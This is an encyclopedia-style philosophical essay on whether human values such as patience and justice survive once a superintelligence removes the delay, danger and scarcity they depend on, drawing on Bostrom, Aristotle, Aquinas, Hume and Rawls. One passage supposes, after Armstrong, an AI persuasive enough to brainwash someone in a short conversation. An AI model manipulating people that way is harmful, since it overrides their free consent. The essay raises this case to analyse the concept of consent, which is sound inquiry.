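# Whether human values can stay stable when a superintelligence changes the world they depend on

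## The argument and its terms

Many of the things people value make sense only while the world is a certain way. Parents teach patience, for example, and friends admire it in one another, because people spend much of their lives waiting for a doctor, a letter, or a small child to finish with a shoelace. If an artificial intelligence (AI) immediately did most of what people now wait for, they would have very little left to be patient about, and so very little to praise. This would happen even if nobody had argued against patience or decided that it was a bad trait.

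Other values may go the same way, and for reasons other than speed. If they do, a very capable AI built to serve human values will change those values by serving them. The argument for thinking so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many human values have *enabling conditions*: facts about the world, such as delay, danger or scarcity, without which the value has no use, point or hold on people.
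2. A superintelligence that serves human values well will change those conditions.
3. Without the conditions, the values lose their use, their point, their hold on people or their meaning.
4. So an AI that serves human values can undo some of them, and human values are not a fixed target for it to aim at.

Premise 1 is a claim about "many" values, which is all it needs to be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a broad version of it in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024). He said that people's goals and "the applied values that we pursue are conditioned on our current location", meaning the projects and predicaments they happen to be in. He compared practical necessities, such as paying rent and brushing teeth, to the exoskeleton that keeps an insect's soft parts in shape. The comparison illustrates the premise more than it argues for it. Philippa Foot, an Oxford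 philosopher who helped to revive the study of the virtues, offers a more exact account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes her view in the 1970s that every virtue corrects some bad or dangerous tendency that human beings generally have. On this view, courage is a virtue because people are prone to too much fear. Foot concluded that "everything is seen to depend on what human nature is like". The conditions in premise 1 therefore include facts about people's make-up as well as facts about queues and harvests.

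Bostrom (2024) presents the extreme case for premise 2 in *Deep Utopia*. He supposes that people build a superintelligence safely, use it well, and reach a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort and human nature itself has become malleable. Two of the book's examples, cited in a review by Hammerton (2024), are nanobots that condition the body during sleep and brain editing that adds knowledge without study. Neither exists, and nobody knows whether either ever will. Premise 2 can also rest on smaller changes. In *Eroding a virtue*, the philosopher Christian Miller (2026) points out that pastors normally spend hours a week preparing a sermon, which an AI can now do in seconds. A milder change affects fewer values, so much of the disagreement over premise 2 is about how far the change will go. Bostrom also uses the extreme case as a "philosophical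 particle accelerator", a way to find out what human values consist of by placing them under conditions they have never faced, and it can serve that purpose even if it never happens.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Bostrom states cautiously. He told Clearer Thinking that some values "seem to be at risk of being undermined" in a world where technology has solved the practical problems, and he is optimistic on balance about living there.

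The second of the conclusion's two claims has support from elsewhere. Some researchers working on making AI serve human values assume that those values are static or singular, according to *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025). In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that no unique, static target exists, because norms shift with culture, institutions and material conditions, and AI systems may also shift the preferences by which people later judge them. In Großmann's account, values would change even if the AI served people badly, whereas in the argument above they change because the AI succeeds in serving them.

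### The words in the argument

A **value** here is anything that people treat as worth having, doing or being and that guides their choices, from friendship to a tidy kitchen. Some writers define the word more narrowly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), for example, excludes whatever is merely useful and counts only what people want to uphold, honour or cherish. The wider definition suits the argument better because it leaves open whether a value that disappears was worth anything in itself.

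That question depends on the difference between **final value**, which a thing has for its own sake, and **instrumental value**, which it has because of what it leads to. A bus ticket has instrumental value, while an evening with an old friend has final value even if nothing comes of it. Many things have both. In *Challenging Utopia*, an undergraduate thesis in cognitive science, Sharpe (2023) makes a similar distinction between the *product value* of a task, which lies in its outcome, and its *process value*, which people find in doing it. Vacuuming usually has only product value, building a sandcastle that the tide will wash away has only process value, and cooking has both for people who like to cook. The two distinctions do not match exactly, because process value, as Sharpe defines it, is whatever a particular person gets out of doing the task, so a bored cook gets none, while a thing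 can have final value whether or not anyone is enjoying it.

A **virtue** is a settled good trait of character, such as the honesty of a shopkeeper who gives a child the right change when the child would never notice being short-changed. On Foot's account, a virtue is a disposition of the will that benefits its possessor or other people and corrects a human failing. *Patience* (Miller and Furr 2024) adds that a virtue has to show in feeling, motive, judgement and behaviour, across different situations and over time. A driver who stays calm in traffic but shouts at the cashier does not have the virtue of patience. Because a virtue is a disposition, someone can have it for years without using it.

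A **practice** is a shared, repeated activity with its own standards for doing it well, such as cooking the Sunday meal or coaching a children's football team.

A **superintelligence** is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking and can therefore reshape the world. Chess programs already beat every human player. A superintelligence would have a similar lead over surgeons, engineers and diplomats at once.

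An AI is **aligned** when it acts on human values or intentions. If someone asks an AI assistant for the cheapest flight to a wedding and it books one that lands the day after, it has followed the instruction but missed the intention. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, distinguishes several things an AI might align with, including instructions, intentions, preferences and values.

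The choice among these matters to the argument. Sharpe claims that an AI can harm humanity even if it is aligned with human goals, and calls this the "success paradox". Her explanation is that people who picture such an AI consider only the achievement of a goal and forget the worth of working towards it. An obvious reply is that such an AI serves people's goals but neglects their values, so better alignment would solve the problem. To answer this, the argument has to assume an AI that gives weight to everything people value, including effort and patience, but still cannot keep all of it because some of those values conflict.

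### Four ways to lose a value

The phrase "use, point, hold or meaning" in premise 3 covers four different events, and showing that one of them occurs does not show that the others do.

**Loss of occasion** happens when a virtue or rule remains correct but no situation calls for it any more. Patience is still a virtue, for example, but as Miller and Furr observe, the first customer at an empty checkout has no use for it.

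**Loss of need** happens when people can continue a practice but nothing depends on their doing it any more. Sharpe imagines a machine in every home that produces any dish on request, like the replicators in *Star Trek*. People could still cook, but skill at it "would become a hobby instead of an asset". How much this would hurt depends on how far people cook in order to feed someone. Arena Magazine's review of *Deep Utopia* reports Bostrom's finding that much of what people call intrinsically valuable owes a large part of its value to being useful, and loses its appeal once their help makes no difference. He reached this finding by thought experiment, so it reflects how such a life looks to people now, which may differ from how it would feel to those living it.

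**Loss of wanting** happens when people stop caring about something because they have it securely. Medieval peasants dreamed of a land of plenty, which The Independent describes as having walls made of sausages and a sky that rained cheese. Bostrom comments that many people now own a full fridge and do not think of it as a fantasy come true. But these people may still value food. If the fridge stayed empty for a week, they would quickly care about food again, which suggests that they had only stopped paying attention to it.

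**Loss of fit** happens when the concept in which people express a value no longer sorts new situations clearly. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) notes that almost everyone would accept a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, while most would object to brainwashing people into obedience. But an AI might be persuasive enough to brainwash someone through such a conversation, and then both verdicts would apply to the same act. Armstrong grants that nobody knows how hard this would be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) finds a similar split in the idea of consent, between explicit approval and a choice free of manipulation. People whom the AI persuaded in ten minutes have approved explicitly, but may well have been manipulated, so whether they "consented" no longer has a clear answer. Loss of fit is a particular problem for alignment because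 *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* requires that a value be clear enough for people to judge an AI's behaviour by it.

Several of these can happen to the same value in turn. People could first stop needing to cook, and a generation later they might stop wanting to.

### Which wish did the undoing

Relief of poverty is a *remedial* value, meaning that its goal is to end something bad, and once that goal is fully achieved there is nothing left to do. A charity worker who closes her office because nobody in the city is poor any longer has got what she worked for. Bostrom's example in the Clearer Thinking interview is the present world minus childhood leukaemia, which "seems just better". The devotion of the nurses on those wards would no longer be needed, but no sane person would bring the disease back to restore it. So when a value disappears because it has been fulfilled,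 its disappearance may simply be a success.

Patience disappears because a different value, the wish to have things quickly, is fulfilled. Whether that is a real loss depends on whether patience was ever good for its own sake or was only a decent way of getting through delays.

A single event can be of both kinds. An AI that ended poverty would fulfil the aim of relieving it and would also deprive generous people of much of their chance to give. Bostrom observes something similar, on a larger scale, in how utopias strike people. Each small improvement to the present world looks plainly good, but the result of enough of them is no longer attractive. He compares this to plastic surgery, where removing a wart improves a face but operation after operation does not. One possible explanation is that each improvement achieves its aim, but together they take away something that none of them was meant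 to affect, such as the chance to be useful to anyone.

### What "stable" could mean

The custom of giving a bed to a stranded traveller would have no use if transport became so reliable that no traveller ever needed one. Whether the value would still be stable depends on which of four things the question is about.

- People may go on *holding* it. They admire it, teach it to their children, and would say so if asked.
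- It may go on *guiding action*. In this story it does not, since nobody arrives at the door.
- It may remain *correct*. If a traveller did turn up one night, the householder still ought to let her in.
- It may remain *intelligible*. Readers of the *Odyssey* understand what a host owes a guest, though few of them have ever had a shipwrecked stranger to dinner.

The four losses damage a value in different ways. Loss of occasion stops the value from guiding action but can leave the rest of it intact, at least for a while. Loss of wanting can lead people to stop holding the value. Loss of need is harder to classify, because people may hold the value and act on it as before even though their main reason for doing so has gone. Loss of fit can make the value's meaning unclear, and once it is unclear what "consent" means, it is also unclear whether "get consent" is still correct advice.

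Much apparent disagreement about the future of human values comes from confusing these senses. One person says that courage will not survive a world without danger, meaning that nobody will do anything brave. Another says that it will, meaning that bravery will still be admirable, and both can be right. The distinction also matters when deciding what an AI should aim at, because a system that learned values from behaviour would stop detecting a value that nobody had occasion to act on, even if that value remained correct.

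### Where the objections strike

Some values may have no significant enabling condition. According to Hammerton, Bostrom suggests that people in a fully solved world could still orient themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, without their efforts having to produce anything. If the deepest human values are like this, premise 1 is true only of the shallower ones.

Premise 2 faces two objections. The first is that some conditions will not change. Two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world cannot both have it, however rich everyone becomes. Miller lists activities that AI is less likely to take over and that still train patience, such as weeding a garden or practising a basketball shot. The second objection concerns the word "serves". An AI that took patience and effort seriously might deliberately leave some needs unmet, in which case good service would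 not remove the conditions.

One objection to premise 3 is the *conditional reading*, on which a value has the form "if the condition holds, do this" and so stays true when the condition is gone. A more practical objection is that people can make new conditions for themselves. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but they choose to use a club because the game depends on that restriction. Bostrom calls this "artificial purpose". If obstacles people choose can replace those they could not avoid, values can keep their point after the old conditions vanish.

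Someone could also accept all three premises without finding the conclusion troubling. Perhaps what disappears was only needed to fix problems, and it ends because they have been fixed. Or perhaps pleasure and beauty on an unprecedented scale would more than make up for the loss. Hammerton presses Bostrom on this second suggestion, because it is easier to say that other goods might compensate for a loss of meaning than to explain how to weigh them against it. In response to the separate claim about a fixed target, Großmann discusses a proposal by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, instead of with any fixed set of values. A moving target is not a problem for that proposal. Großmann thinks it is more plausible than the search for one correct set of values, but adds that somebody then has to define a fair process.

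## Patience and other virtues that need hardship

Some virtues are more at risk than others when people lose occasions to use them, especially virtues for dealing with something unwelcome. Courage deals with danger, fortitude with pain, and patience with delay. Patience is the best one to examine, because a fast machine removes delay first and because both psychologists and philosophers have studied how people handle it. How much of patience an AI could make unnecessary depends on what patience is, and the people who study it disagree about that.

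### Four accounts of patience

In a June 2026 article on AI and patience for The Conversation, Miller defines patience as responding calmly when reaching one's goals takes longer than one wants. In a stricter academic account, he and the psychologist Michael Furr say that a person can be patient with slow progress only if it is slower than they want. On this account, a nurse who sets aside forty minutes to help a frail man eat his lunch is not being patient with him unless she wants him to hurry, perhaps because three other patients are waiting.

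The philosopher Nicolas Bommarito denies that patience requires waiting. He describes a woman who puts up with an ill-tempered colleague's snide remarks but isn't waiting for anything. Miller and Furr reply that she must have some goal, if only to reach the end of the conversation, and that the remarks delay it. Their reply is a little strained, since one can describe almost anything unpleasant as delaying its own end. If Bommarito is right, people would still often need patience after an AI abolished waiting, as long as it didn't also remove irritations like the colleague's remarks.

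Joseph Kupfer ties patience more tightly to waiting. His article *When Waiting Is Weightless* (2007), quoted in Matthew Pianalto's *Patience and Practical Wisdom*, defines patience as "the disposition to accept delays in satisfying our desires", provided that the circumstances or the desires themselves warrant the delay. On this account, a machine can remove the occasion for patience just by making a delay avoidable, even while the delay continues. A man who waits three weeks for a biopsy result because the laboratory needs three weeks is accepting a warranted delay. If an AI could read the slide in a second but the hospital hasn't switched it on, the circumstances no longer warrant the delay, so his calm no longer counts as patience and may be closer to meekness.

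Pianalto thinks this is too narrow. His book *On Patience* (2016) treats calm waiting, endurance, tolerance of other people and perseverance as parts of a single virtue. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On Patience*, a review of the book, describes three drafts of his definition. The last defines patience as the disposition to accept unavoidable burdens, as well as avoidable ones that a person can reasonably judge it wise to accept. The second clause covers someone who learns Italian the slow way before meeting her in-laws, although an earpiece would translate for her. The reviewer points out that a person needs practical wisdom to judge which burdens are worth accepting before she can be patient, which seems to weaken the book's claim that patience is the foundation of the other virtues.

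The psychologist Kate Sweeny starts from impatience instead. Sweeny (2024), in *On (Im)Patience*, treats it as an emotion people feel when a delay strikes them as unfair, unreasonable or inappropriate, and treats patience as whatever they do to manage that emotion. A driver in a traffic jam can put on a podcast, breathe deeply, or tell herself that for an hour nobody can ask her for anything. Sweeny accepts that people can be patient only when they feel impatient. Miller and Furr's perfectly patient person, who feels no irritation, would have nothing to be patient about. Sweeny leaves it to philosophers to decide whether patience is a virtue, though in *Patience Is a Process, Not a Virtue* she recommends the humbler view, that it is a process, as more useful. If patience is only a remedy for an unpleasant feeling, people lose nothing when they no longer need it.

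### Which delays a machine could remove

Delays can be sorted using Kupfer's proviso that either circumstances or the desire itself may warrant a delay, which is a good way to tell them apart. Circumstances cause the queue at the licensing office, the week in the archive and the fortnight in bed with a fever. The person wants the licence, the missing document or her health, and would take it at once if she could. A very capable AI could probably remove most delays of this sort, though perhaps not all, since a drug trial may have to run for years to measure the drug's long-term effects.

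Other delays are part of what people want. Someone who has apologised to her sister is waiting for her sister to forgive her. An AI might find a message that would win the sister over by dinner time, but forgiveness engineered by a machine is not what she was waiting for. Politics has similar delays on a larger scale, since the other party could still vote against an excellent compromise drafted by an AI. Baylor University's *Testing Patience* quotes Eamonn Callan, who thinks citizens will need patience "so long, that is, as our politics are not utopian", because public life keeps disappointing their hopes and diluting their ideals.

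A drug might dull grief, but many widowers would refuse it because mourning is one of the ways they go on loving their wives. Parents who are tired of helping a three-year-old with shoelaces do not want the child to skip straight to age ten. Whether people would want to skip the work of learning depends on their aim. Someone who needs a working knowledge of tax law would gladly acquire it overnight, but a pianist who wants to work her way into a sonata would not want to gain the ability to play it that way. Pianalto observes that waiting for students to master something is part of a teacher's task, so anyone who aspires to be a good teacher must also aspire to be a patient one.

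Many delays would therefore survive, including some of those that matter most to people. If Miller and Furr are right, though, a delay calls for patience only when someone wants it to be shorter. A grandmother with a free afternoon needs no patience to wait for a shoelace to be tied. But if she got everything else at once, she might start to want the shoelace tied at once too.

An occasion for patience can also disappear without the delay getting any shorter. Miller and Furr say that a shopper too absorbed in his phone to notice the queue is not exercising patience. Sweeny counts distraction as patience if the shopper reaches for his phone because he is getting impatient, but says that someone who packs a book for a long flight is planning ahead. On both accounts, phones have been removing occasions for patience for years.

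### Shorter waits and rising expectations

The best-known figures on how speed affects waiting come from online video. *Video Stream Quality Impacts Viewer Behavior* (Krishnan and Sitaraman, 2012) used records from Akamai, a company that delivers online content. The records covered 6.7 million viewers and 23 million videos over ten days, according to TV Technology's *Research quantifies how video stream quality affects viewer behavior*. Krishnan and Sitaraman could not assign people to slow videos at random, so they compared viewers who had a problem with similar viewers who did not. Viewers began to give up when a video took more than two seconds to start, and each further second raised the abandonment rate by 5.8%.

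Streaming Media's *Frustrated Video Viewers Often Don't Come Back, Finds Study* reports that people on mobile connections waited longer for a video to start than people with fibre at home, who were used to fast starts and left when they didn't get one. This is what we would expect if fast service teaches people to want faster service, but there are other explanations. A passenger on a train may have nothing better to do than wait, and a five-second pause is better evidence of a fault on a good line than on a poor one. Viewers also lose nothing by closing a video, so doing it quickly is hardly a vice. The figures show how long people waited but don't measure how much they minded.

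Sweeny studies how much people mind waiting. In *Testing the Process Model of Patience*, Sweeny, Hawes and Karaman report three studies in which more than 1,400 people, by Sweeny's count, read about familiar delays and said how they would feel. The researchers randomly assigned them to different versions of each scenario. People reported more impatience when a delay ran longer than they expected, but a delay shorter than expected did not reduce their impatience. Sweeny suggests it is as if a timer starts when the wait should have ended. The examples in UC Riverside (2024) fit this: a traffic jam outside rush hour, and a meeting that should have finished fifteen minutes ago. Surprisingly, the actual length of a delay has so far shown no effect on impatience. These were imagined waits and people's own reports of their feelings, and Sweeny asks for more research before anyone relies on the finding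 that length has no effect.

If it holds up, making the world faster will not by itself remove the need for patience, because people will come to expect the faster pace. Miller predicts this for AI. Someone with a new computer is impressed by its speed for a while, then takes it for granted and gets angry when a presentation takes a few moments to load. He thinks AI tools will make immediate and complete answers feel normal, and that people will become impatient with the research and writing that used to train them in patience. He acknowledges that research on AI and patience is "still in its infancy" and that he is inferring from what psychologists know about adaptation in general.

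People do not always prefer speed, though. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes a study in which participants who got an AI's answers after two seconds rated them as less thoughtful and less useful than participants who waited longer did. Many took the pause to mean that the system was thinking. As Sweeny's theory would predict, people do not object to a delay that looks like care.

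This evidence suggests that in the near future people will still have occasions for patience, but the delays will be shorter and people will get worse at tolerating them. People would have no occasion for patience only if delays disappeared, or if service kept improving after people had stopped expecting it to.

### Gods, saints and the Isles of the Blessed

Philosophers have thought about life without hardship for more than two thousand years, usually by asking about gods or the dead. In Book X, chapter 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks which virtuous acts anyone could attribute to the gods. He finds it absurd to picture them making contracts and returning deposits, so they do not act justly. They cannot be brave because they face no dangers. He doubts that they are generous, since it is unclear whom they would give to or whether they have money. Praising them for temperance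 would be in poor taste, since they have no bad appetites to control. Aristotle does not think the gods are missing anything. He concludes that they contemplate, and that human happiness is greatest where it most resembles theirs.

Cicero applied the thought to human beings in the *Hortensius*, a lost dialogue in praise of philosophy. Augustine preserves the passage in *On the Trinity* (XIV.9). Cicero imagines the dead living for ever on the Isles of the Blessed. They need no eloquence, because there are no law courts. They need no courage, because there is no toil or danger, and no justice, because nobody else has anything for them to covet (David Hume later built a theory of justice on a similar idea). They need no temperance, because they have no lusts to govern, and no prudence, because there are no evils to tell from goods. Only knowledge is left to make them happy. Cicero identifies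 the condition that gives each of the four chief virtues its use, then removes it. His reasoning follows premises 1 to 3 of the present argument, with an afterlife in place of a superintelligence.

In *City of God* (XIV.9), Augustine concedes that patience will not be eternal, because people need it only where there are evils to bear. He takes a psalm's promise that the patience of the poor will not perish for ever to mean that the good they reach through patience will last. He defends the four chief virtues more firmly. In *On the Trinity* he grants that their present work, such as helping the wretched and bearing troubles, will end, but says that justice will continue as obedience to God and courage as holding firmly to him. A sceptic could answer that these are different virtues with the same names.

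In the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, question 67), Thomas Aquinas tries to explain what remains of the moral virtues after this life by dividing each into a material and a formal element. The material element is the feelings and actions the virtue deals with, such as fear of death, appetite for food, or buying and selling. The formal element is the order that reason gives them. After this life, he says, the material element ends and the formal element remains, more perfect than before. A patient woman in a world without delays would therefore still govern her desires by her judgement, and she would meet a delay calmly if one arose. This is the conditional reading applied to character. When Aquinas discusses patience itself later in the work, he is closer to Augustine and says that in heaven it will consist in enjoying the goods that people once hoped to reach by enduring.

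Martha Nussbaum treats the same list of things that gods cannot do as a list of what they lack. In *The Therapy of Desire* (1994) she argues that courage, as people know it, involves risking death, so beings who cannot die cannot have it. Temperance would change if no excess could make anyone ill, as would generosity if nobody needed anything to live. Even a parent's love would be different if she could never give up her life for her child. Nussbaum thinks a deathless life would have different values from a mortal one, but she does not claim it would be worthless. On that view, the perfected courage of Aquinas's saints is a different thing from the courage of a soldier or a firefighter.

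Her condition is harder to remove than Cicero's. If an AI cured every disease, people could still be hurt falling off a roof. Much of the courage people show in an ordinary year also has little to do with death. Someone who tells an old friend that he drinks too much, for example, risks the friendship, and would risk it even if both of them were immortal.

### Whether an unused virtue lasts

Aquinas's reply requires a disposition that exists without being exercised. This is possible in principle, since a wineglass is fragile even if it sits in a cabinet for sixty years. But a glass doesn't become fragile through practice, whereas people acquire moral virtue, according to the *Nicomachean Ethics*, by repeating virtuous acts, as builders learn to build by building. Aristotle also says that virtue lasts because happy people spend their lives exercising it and so do not forget it. He allows that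 someone could possess virtue and sleep through his whole life, but adds that nobody would call such a man happy.

Aquinas believes that God can give people virtues directly, and most of his saints had plenty of practice before they died. Neither point helps a child who is born after the delays have gone. A drug or a change to the brain might make such a child calm, but Miller and Furr would not count the result as patience. They require a person to achieve calm through her own difficult efforts, and they exclude calm that comes from drugs, hypnosis or neurological damage. But if two people feel, judge and behave alike for fifty years, it seems a little snobbish to call only one of them virtuous because of how she started, particularly as Miller and Furr accept that upbringing can contribute a good deal to patience. Still, somebody would have to want the drug, and it is hard to see why anyone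 would in a world without delays.

Keeping a virtue is a separate problem. Earlier in the *Summa* (I-II, question 53), Aquinas says that virtues weaken when people stop using them, because the passions those virtues moderated gradually get out of hand. The saints in heaven have no unruly passions, so his reply works for them. People served by a superintelligence would have the same tempers as before and, if Miller is right, higher expectations, so by Aquinas's own account his reply fails for them.

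Recent research on skills supports his point about disuse. In *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), Cash, Kelly and colleagues review studies of people handing mental work to an AI. One concerns endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In the three months before they had an AI detection tool, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in about 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the tool. Something else may have changed between the two periods, and the reviewers say only that the tool may have led the skill to decay.

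In another study in the review, on learning a new skill, high-school students practised new mathematics with an AI that would solve the problems for them. They did better in practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test that everyone took without it. Another group used an AI tutor that questioned them about what they knew and didn't give them the answers. These students did no worse on the test than those who had practised without AI. The effect on learning therefore depends largely on whether the student or the AI does the work.

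Cash and colleagues are more hopeful about basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention. They infer this from training programmes, which have mostly improved people's performance on the tasks they trained for and little else. Abilities that are so hard to improve may also be hard to weaken. But they note that schooling does seem to change basic abilities modestly, and that nobody knows what handing work to AI for decades, or from early childhood, would do. They also list as an open question how handing work to AI affects people's dispositions towards thinking.

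Patience probably has something of both. In Sweeny's studies, the traits most consistently associated with it were low impulsivity, mindfulness, flexibility in handling emotions, empathy and agreeableness, and she considers the possibility that being a patient person just means having traits like these. People also use these traits to handle anger, fear and boredom, and would still do so if they never had to queue. But Miller and Furr think patience also requires good judgement about how long to stay calm. In their view, someone who hangs up on the cable company after thirty minutes has not failed to be patient, while being perfectly serene after more than sixty is a fault. People presumably learn this judgement from being kept waiting, and could lose it without practice, as the endoscopists may have lost some of their skill at spotting adenomas. If waiting disappeared, people would probably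 keep their self-control but lose their judgement about how long to stay calm.

How much it matters if people become less patient depends on whether situations that require patience could return. An endoscopist still needs to be able to spot abnormalities herself when the system is down. But if nobody ever had to wait again, being unable to wait patiently would do no practical harm, and would be a loss only if patience is good in itself. The philosopher Denise Vigani thinks it is, because she sees it as a good way of relating to what is temporary. Kupfer thinks patience is a tool that can serve good or bad ends, including bank robbery.

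### Practice elsewhere and a changed virtue

Miller advises people to choose the slower path deliberately, put AI tools away for a while, and train their patience in the garden or on the basketball court. He also wants schools and churches to reward intellectual effort even when it is inefficient. This advice assumes that patience carries over from one part of life to another. Miller compares patience to a muscle but mentions no study that tests the comparison. In the research on mental training that Cash and colleagues cite, the gains stayed close to the trained task. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a related worry about Pianalto's book: studies in social psychology suggest that situations may explain people's conduct better than general traits do, so someone who is patient in the garden might not be patient elsewhere.

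Of the virtues on Cicero's islands, patience may be among the easiest to maintain by choice, because people can practise it safely. A jigsaw puzzle takes time, and the delay is real even though the puzzler chose it. Physical courage is harder to practise, because a simulator isn't dangerous once the pupil knows she is in one, so she has to do something that could actually hurt her. Generosity towards people in need is harder still, because it requires somebody in need, and no giver can decently arrange for that. Whether a society should keep some hardship for the sake of virtue is a further question.

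People may also need patience in times of plenty. Pianalto reports that al-Ghazali, in the medieval Islamic treatise *On Patience and Thankfulness*, claimed that patience is harder in well-being than in tribulation. For al-Ghazali, patience is steadfastness against desire, and good fortune tempts people to set aside their commitments for a while. An AI that gave everyone what they wanted would make this kind of patience more necessary than ever.

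Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, would welcome that sort of revision. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she argues that people have to adapt the virtues to the technologies they live with, and she describes a set of "technomoral" virtues for a time when nobody can foresee what the next technology will do. They include self-control, courage and flexibility, and she treats patience as part of flexibility. In a 2010 article on social networking, she argued that people learn patience partly through face-to-face conversation, because they cannot easily leave when the other person becomes dull, as they can online. An AI companion that answers at once and never loses track of the conversation would make the contrast sharper. Someone who had talked to it all day might need a good deal of patience to listen to a friend repeat a story.

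Aquinas's distinction helps decide whether a virtue that has changed this much is still patience. If people who sit through the parking dispute, or stay steady in the middle of plenty, are still keeping their desires from outrunning their judgement, then the formal element has survived and only its material is new. But somebody has to keep teaching patience, and that requires people to keep admiring it. *Patience and Purpose in the Pursuit of Personal Projects*, from the University of Notre Dame, discusses a 1997 book by the theologian David Bailey Harned, who thinks that patience has seemed outdated since the industrial revolution and that people now confuse it with passivity. If he is right, people began to lose respect for patience while they still had many things to wait for, but this is one theologian's reading of two centuries, and nobody has measured it.

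## Justice in a world without scarcity

The philosopher David Hume developed Cicero's remark that nobody needs justice on the Isles of the Blessed into a full argument. His argument is still the most developed case that a central value lapses once people have all they need.

### Hume's four societies

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume claims that usefulness to the public is the only origin of justice and the only source of its merit. To support this, he imagines changing one fact about human life at a time and asks whether people would still have justice.

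Hume first imagines that nature gives everyone whatever they could want without work. The weather makes clothes unnecessary, and people spend their days on music, poetry and friendship. Other virtues would flourish, he says, but "the cautious, jealous virtue of justice would never once have been dreamed of". If someone took something of mine, I could just reach for another as good. People already treat air this way, and nobody wrongs others by using a lot of it. Next he leaves goods as scarce as they are now but makes everyone care about other people as much as about themselves. They would not need boundary stones between their fields, or contracts, since they would help each other anyway. He thinks happy marriages already come close to this.

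The other two societies are grim. In one, survivors of a shipwreck may take whatever will save them, no matter who owned it before. In the other, a decent man who has fallen among ruffians, far from any law, may arm himself with the nearest sword, no matter whose it is.

In all four cases justice is useless, and Hume thinks it has no force. Ordinary life lies in between. People favour themselves and their friends but can learn to behave fairly, and nature gives them little without work but a good deal in return for it. Rules of property are useful in these conditions, and Hume concludes that all their authority comes from their usefulness. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, in a passage reprinted in *Justice and Property*, he argued that the sense of justice cannot rest on eternal relations that bind everyone, because a change in people's temper and circumstances would entirely alter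 their duties. If he is right, justice is not a fixed target for an AI.

Hume's argument covers only part of what people usually mean by "justice". According to Cruise, in *Hume's Account of the Scope of Justice*, many readers think that Hume's account applies almost exclusively to property and find it implausibly narrow. Tebble (2016), in *On the Circumstances of Justice*, cites the philosopher Jonathan Harrison's objection that people in a land of plenty would still need rules to protect them from one another if they were sometimes malevolent.

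### Rawls and the problem of the temples

In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) defines "the circumstances of justice" as the normal conditions under which human cooperation is both possible and necessary. Some are facts about the world. People share a territory, their powers are similar enough that nobody can dominate the rest, and resources are moderately scarce. Others are facts about the people themselves, who have different plans for their lives, limited knowledge and imperfect judgement, and so make conflicting claims. Rawls makes a milder claim than Hume, that without these circumstances there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be none for physical courage if nothing threatened life and limb.

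Rawls says he adds nothing essential to Hume, but he gives more weight to disagreement. Saints can be as bitterly opposed as anyone else if their ideals differ. Tebble, building on a point of G. A. Cohen's, argues that disagreement of this sort makes scarcity irrelevant. Suppose that building materials are unlimited. Three faiths would still be in conflict if one requires a temple, another requires that only its own temple be built, and a third forbids temples altogether.

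Tebble thinks people also need justice because nobody can collect in one place all the knowledge about how best to use what a society produces. They would need justice for this reason even if they agreed about everything. A superintelligence could presumably collect far more of that knowledge than any government has, so if Tebble is right, its intelligence may be a greater threat to justice than the abundance it creates.

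### False, idle or unnoticed

Hume says that justice would never occur to people living in abundance. He concludes, "By rendering justice totally useless, you thereby totally destroy its essence". This conclusion is about what justice is, rather than what people would think of, so it could be false even if his remark about abundance is true. Similarly, people on an island without snakes would never have invented antivenom, but it would still work if a snake arrived.

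Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, makes the distinction precise, though he is criticizing a lesson others have drawn from Hume, not Hume himself. He separates the conditions in which people need rules of justice, the conditions in which such rules emerge, and the conditions in which the standard of justice applies. He imagines people who have lived under fair rules for so long that they now follow them from their own motives, without penalties and whether or not they expect others to do the same. They no longer need the rules, but they still want different things, and they settle their differences exactly as the rules would have. Justice applies to them, and they satisfy it without having to think about it. It probably applies to Hume's happy couples too. They never discuss who owns what, but if the husband secretly gambled away their savings, his wife would soon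 notice the injustice.

Abundance removes conflicts instead of settling them. Estlund accepts that if nothing put people at odds, their arrangements would be neither just nor unjust. On the conditional reading, though, the principle that people should divide scarce goods fairly would still be true. If a village's only well began to run dry, the villagers would immediately owe one another fair shares of the water.

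Hume could reply that such a principle has no authority apart from its usefulness, but his thought experiments do not establish this. People would not make promises in a world where they never had to rely on each other, but it does not follow that a promise binds people only because promising is useful. Hume's opponents can accept everything he says about the land of plenty and still disagree with him about why people should be just in the actual world.

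Estlund adds that the conditions a standard needs in order to apply cannot themselves violate it. Conflict between people's interests is therefore not in itself unjust. A world without such conflict would not be unjust either, so anyone who regrets the prospect of that world has to appeal to a value other than justice.

### When justice has work to do

Hume's claim that justice does not apply under extreme scarcity is doubtful as well. He asks whether anyone would call it a crime if starving people seized bread and divided it equally. Probably no one would, but an equal division looks like justice, and a man who took three shares would wrong the others. *Scarcity and the Demands of Justice* (Hubin, 1989) examines what justice requires when even the wisest use of resources could not give everyone an acceptable minimum, a case that Hume and Rawls had left outside their principles. If justice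 requires anything in that case, it still applies when scarcity is worse than moderate.

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf argues in *The circumstances of justice* (2006) that the usual conditions for justice, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness, are neither necessary nor sufficient. They are not sufficient because two farmers can meet both conditions and still be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by stealing from the other, whatever the other does. Both steal, so there is no justice between them, and both end up worse off than if neither had stolen.

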